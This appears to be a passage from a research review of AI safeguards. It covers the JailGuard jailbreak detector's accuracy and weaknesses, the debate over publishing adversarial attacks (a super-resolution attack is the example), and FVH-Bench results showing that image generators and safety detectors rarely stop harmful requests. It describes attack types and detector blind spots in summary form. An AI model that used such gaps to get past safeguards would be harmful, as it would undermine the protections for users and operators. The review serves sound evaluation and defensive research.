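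Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 inputs, including 15 types of attack. Some attacks were jailbreaks, and others were meant to make the model do a different task from the one its user wanted. JailGuard was 86.14% accurate on text, compared with 74.33% for SmoothLLM, the best earlier method. On images, it was 82.90% accurate, compared with 70.70% for the best rival. JailGuard caught 86% of text attacks and SmoothLLM caught 45%, a much larger difference than in accuracy.

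These scores are probably optimistic. The team tuned the detector on 70% of the collection, then reported results for all of it. Attacks also made up 40% of the inputs, far more than most services would receive. JailGuard wrongly flags about 14% of harmless text. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were attacks, it would catch about 86 and flag about 1,370 harmless requests. At that rate, a company could use it to choose requests for a second check, but could hardly block everything it flagged.

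Querying the model eight times for each input is also expensive, although the researchers found that four copies worked nearly as well. Adding text to 200 attacks to mislead the part of JailGuard that looks for important sentences lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points. The main tests used GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, which are now old, and the researchers recommend retuning the detector for each new model.

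### The case for publishing attacks

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on super-resolution software, which enlarges a small picture and fills in the missing detail. The attack makes changes to the small picture that are hard to see but badly distort the enlarged one. Researchers often justify publishing such attacks by arguing that finding a weakness helps developers fix it.

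The team then retrained one of the models, LIIF, on 8,000 clean images and 100 adversarial ones. Its score on CLEVER, a robustness measure (lower is better here), improved from 0.1645 to 0.1225. Retraining on the clean images alone improved it only to 0.1642. Image quality hardly changed when clean pictures were enlarged to double size, going from 32.1745 to 32.1808 decibels.

The clean-only comparison is good evidence that the adversarial images, rather than the extra training, caused the difference in score. But this is one result for one model, with no repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance. CLEVER estimates robustness without attacking the model, so the result doesn't show how well the retrained version would resist a new attack. It also has little bearing on jailbreaks, where the developer has to block harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

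The defences above are better evidence for the general claim. The JailGuard team built its collection from published attacks, and the PromptGuard and IGD teams tested their defences on published attacks. Without these, the teams would have had to invent their own attacks or rely on ordinary unsafe prompts.

Publishing attacks can also help people who want to misuse the models. A paper can save them months of work, and Huang and colleagues also released their code. The argument for publishing is that determined attackers may find the same weakness anyway, and that most developers would find a secret flaw harder to fix. Researchers can also warn the affected companies first and delay releasing working code.

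This reply is stronger for commercial services than for downloadable models, because a company can update its service for everyone at once, while nobody can repair copies that have already been downloaded. For downloadable models, publishing mainly benefits future models, but the risk begins immediately. Describing the weakness in general terms and withholding the code seems a reasonable compromise, though it makes the results harder for others to check.

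Some attacks have protective uses. Huang and colleagues suggest adding their distortion to photo agencies' small preview images, so that anyone who enlarged a preview instead of buying the original would get a spoiled picture.

### Image safeguards in 2026

The dblp record dates from August 2025, so it doesn't cover Huang's work from 2026, and no other source found so far confirms a new preprint from that year. The best recent evidence on image safeguards comes from other researchers.

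*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent image generators with 669 requests for pictures that could help someone do harm, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. The generators refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but the pictures it did make scored highest for fulfilling the harmful request, at 4.93 out of 5. Three AI models gave these scores, which agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 300 images.

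Existing safety detectors also did poorly, and the five dedicated detectors caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of 500 harmful images. One of them, Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6% when given only the image and 43.0% when also given the prompt. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check separately for each kind of harmful use, which caught 90.8% with no false alarms on 200 harmless images. However, they designed this method around the benchmark's categories, and 200 images are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

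The benchmark was designed to test content other than nudity and gore. Its results show a gap in defences like PromptGuard and IGD, whose training focused on openly offensive content, because an image such as a forged medical record contains nothing offensive to detect. The results don't show that generators have become worse at refusing nudity and gore.
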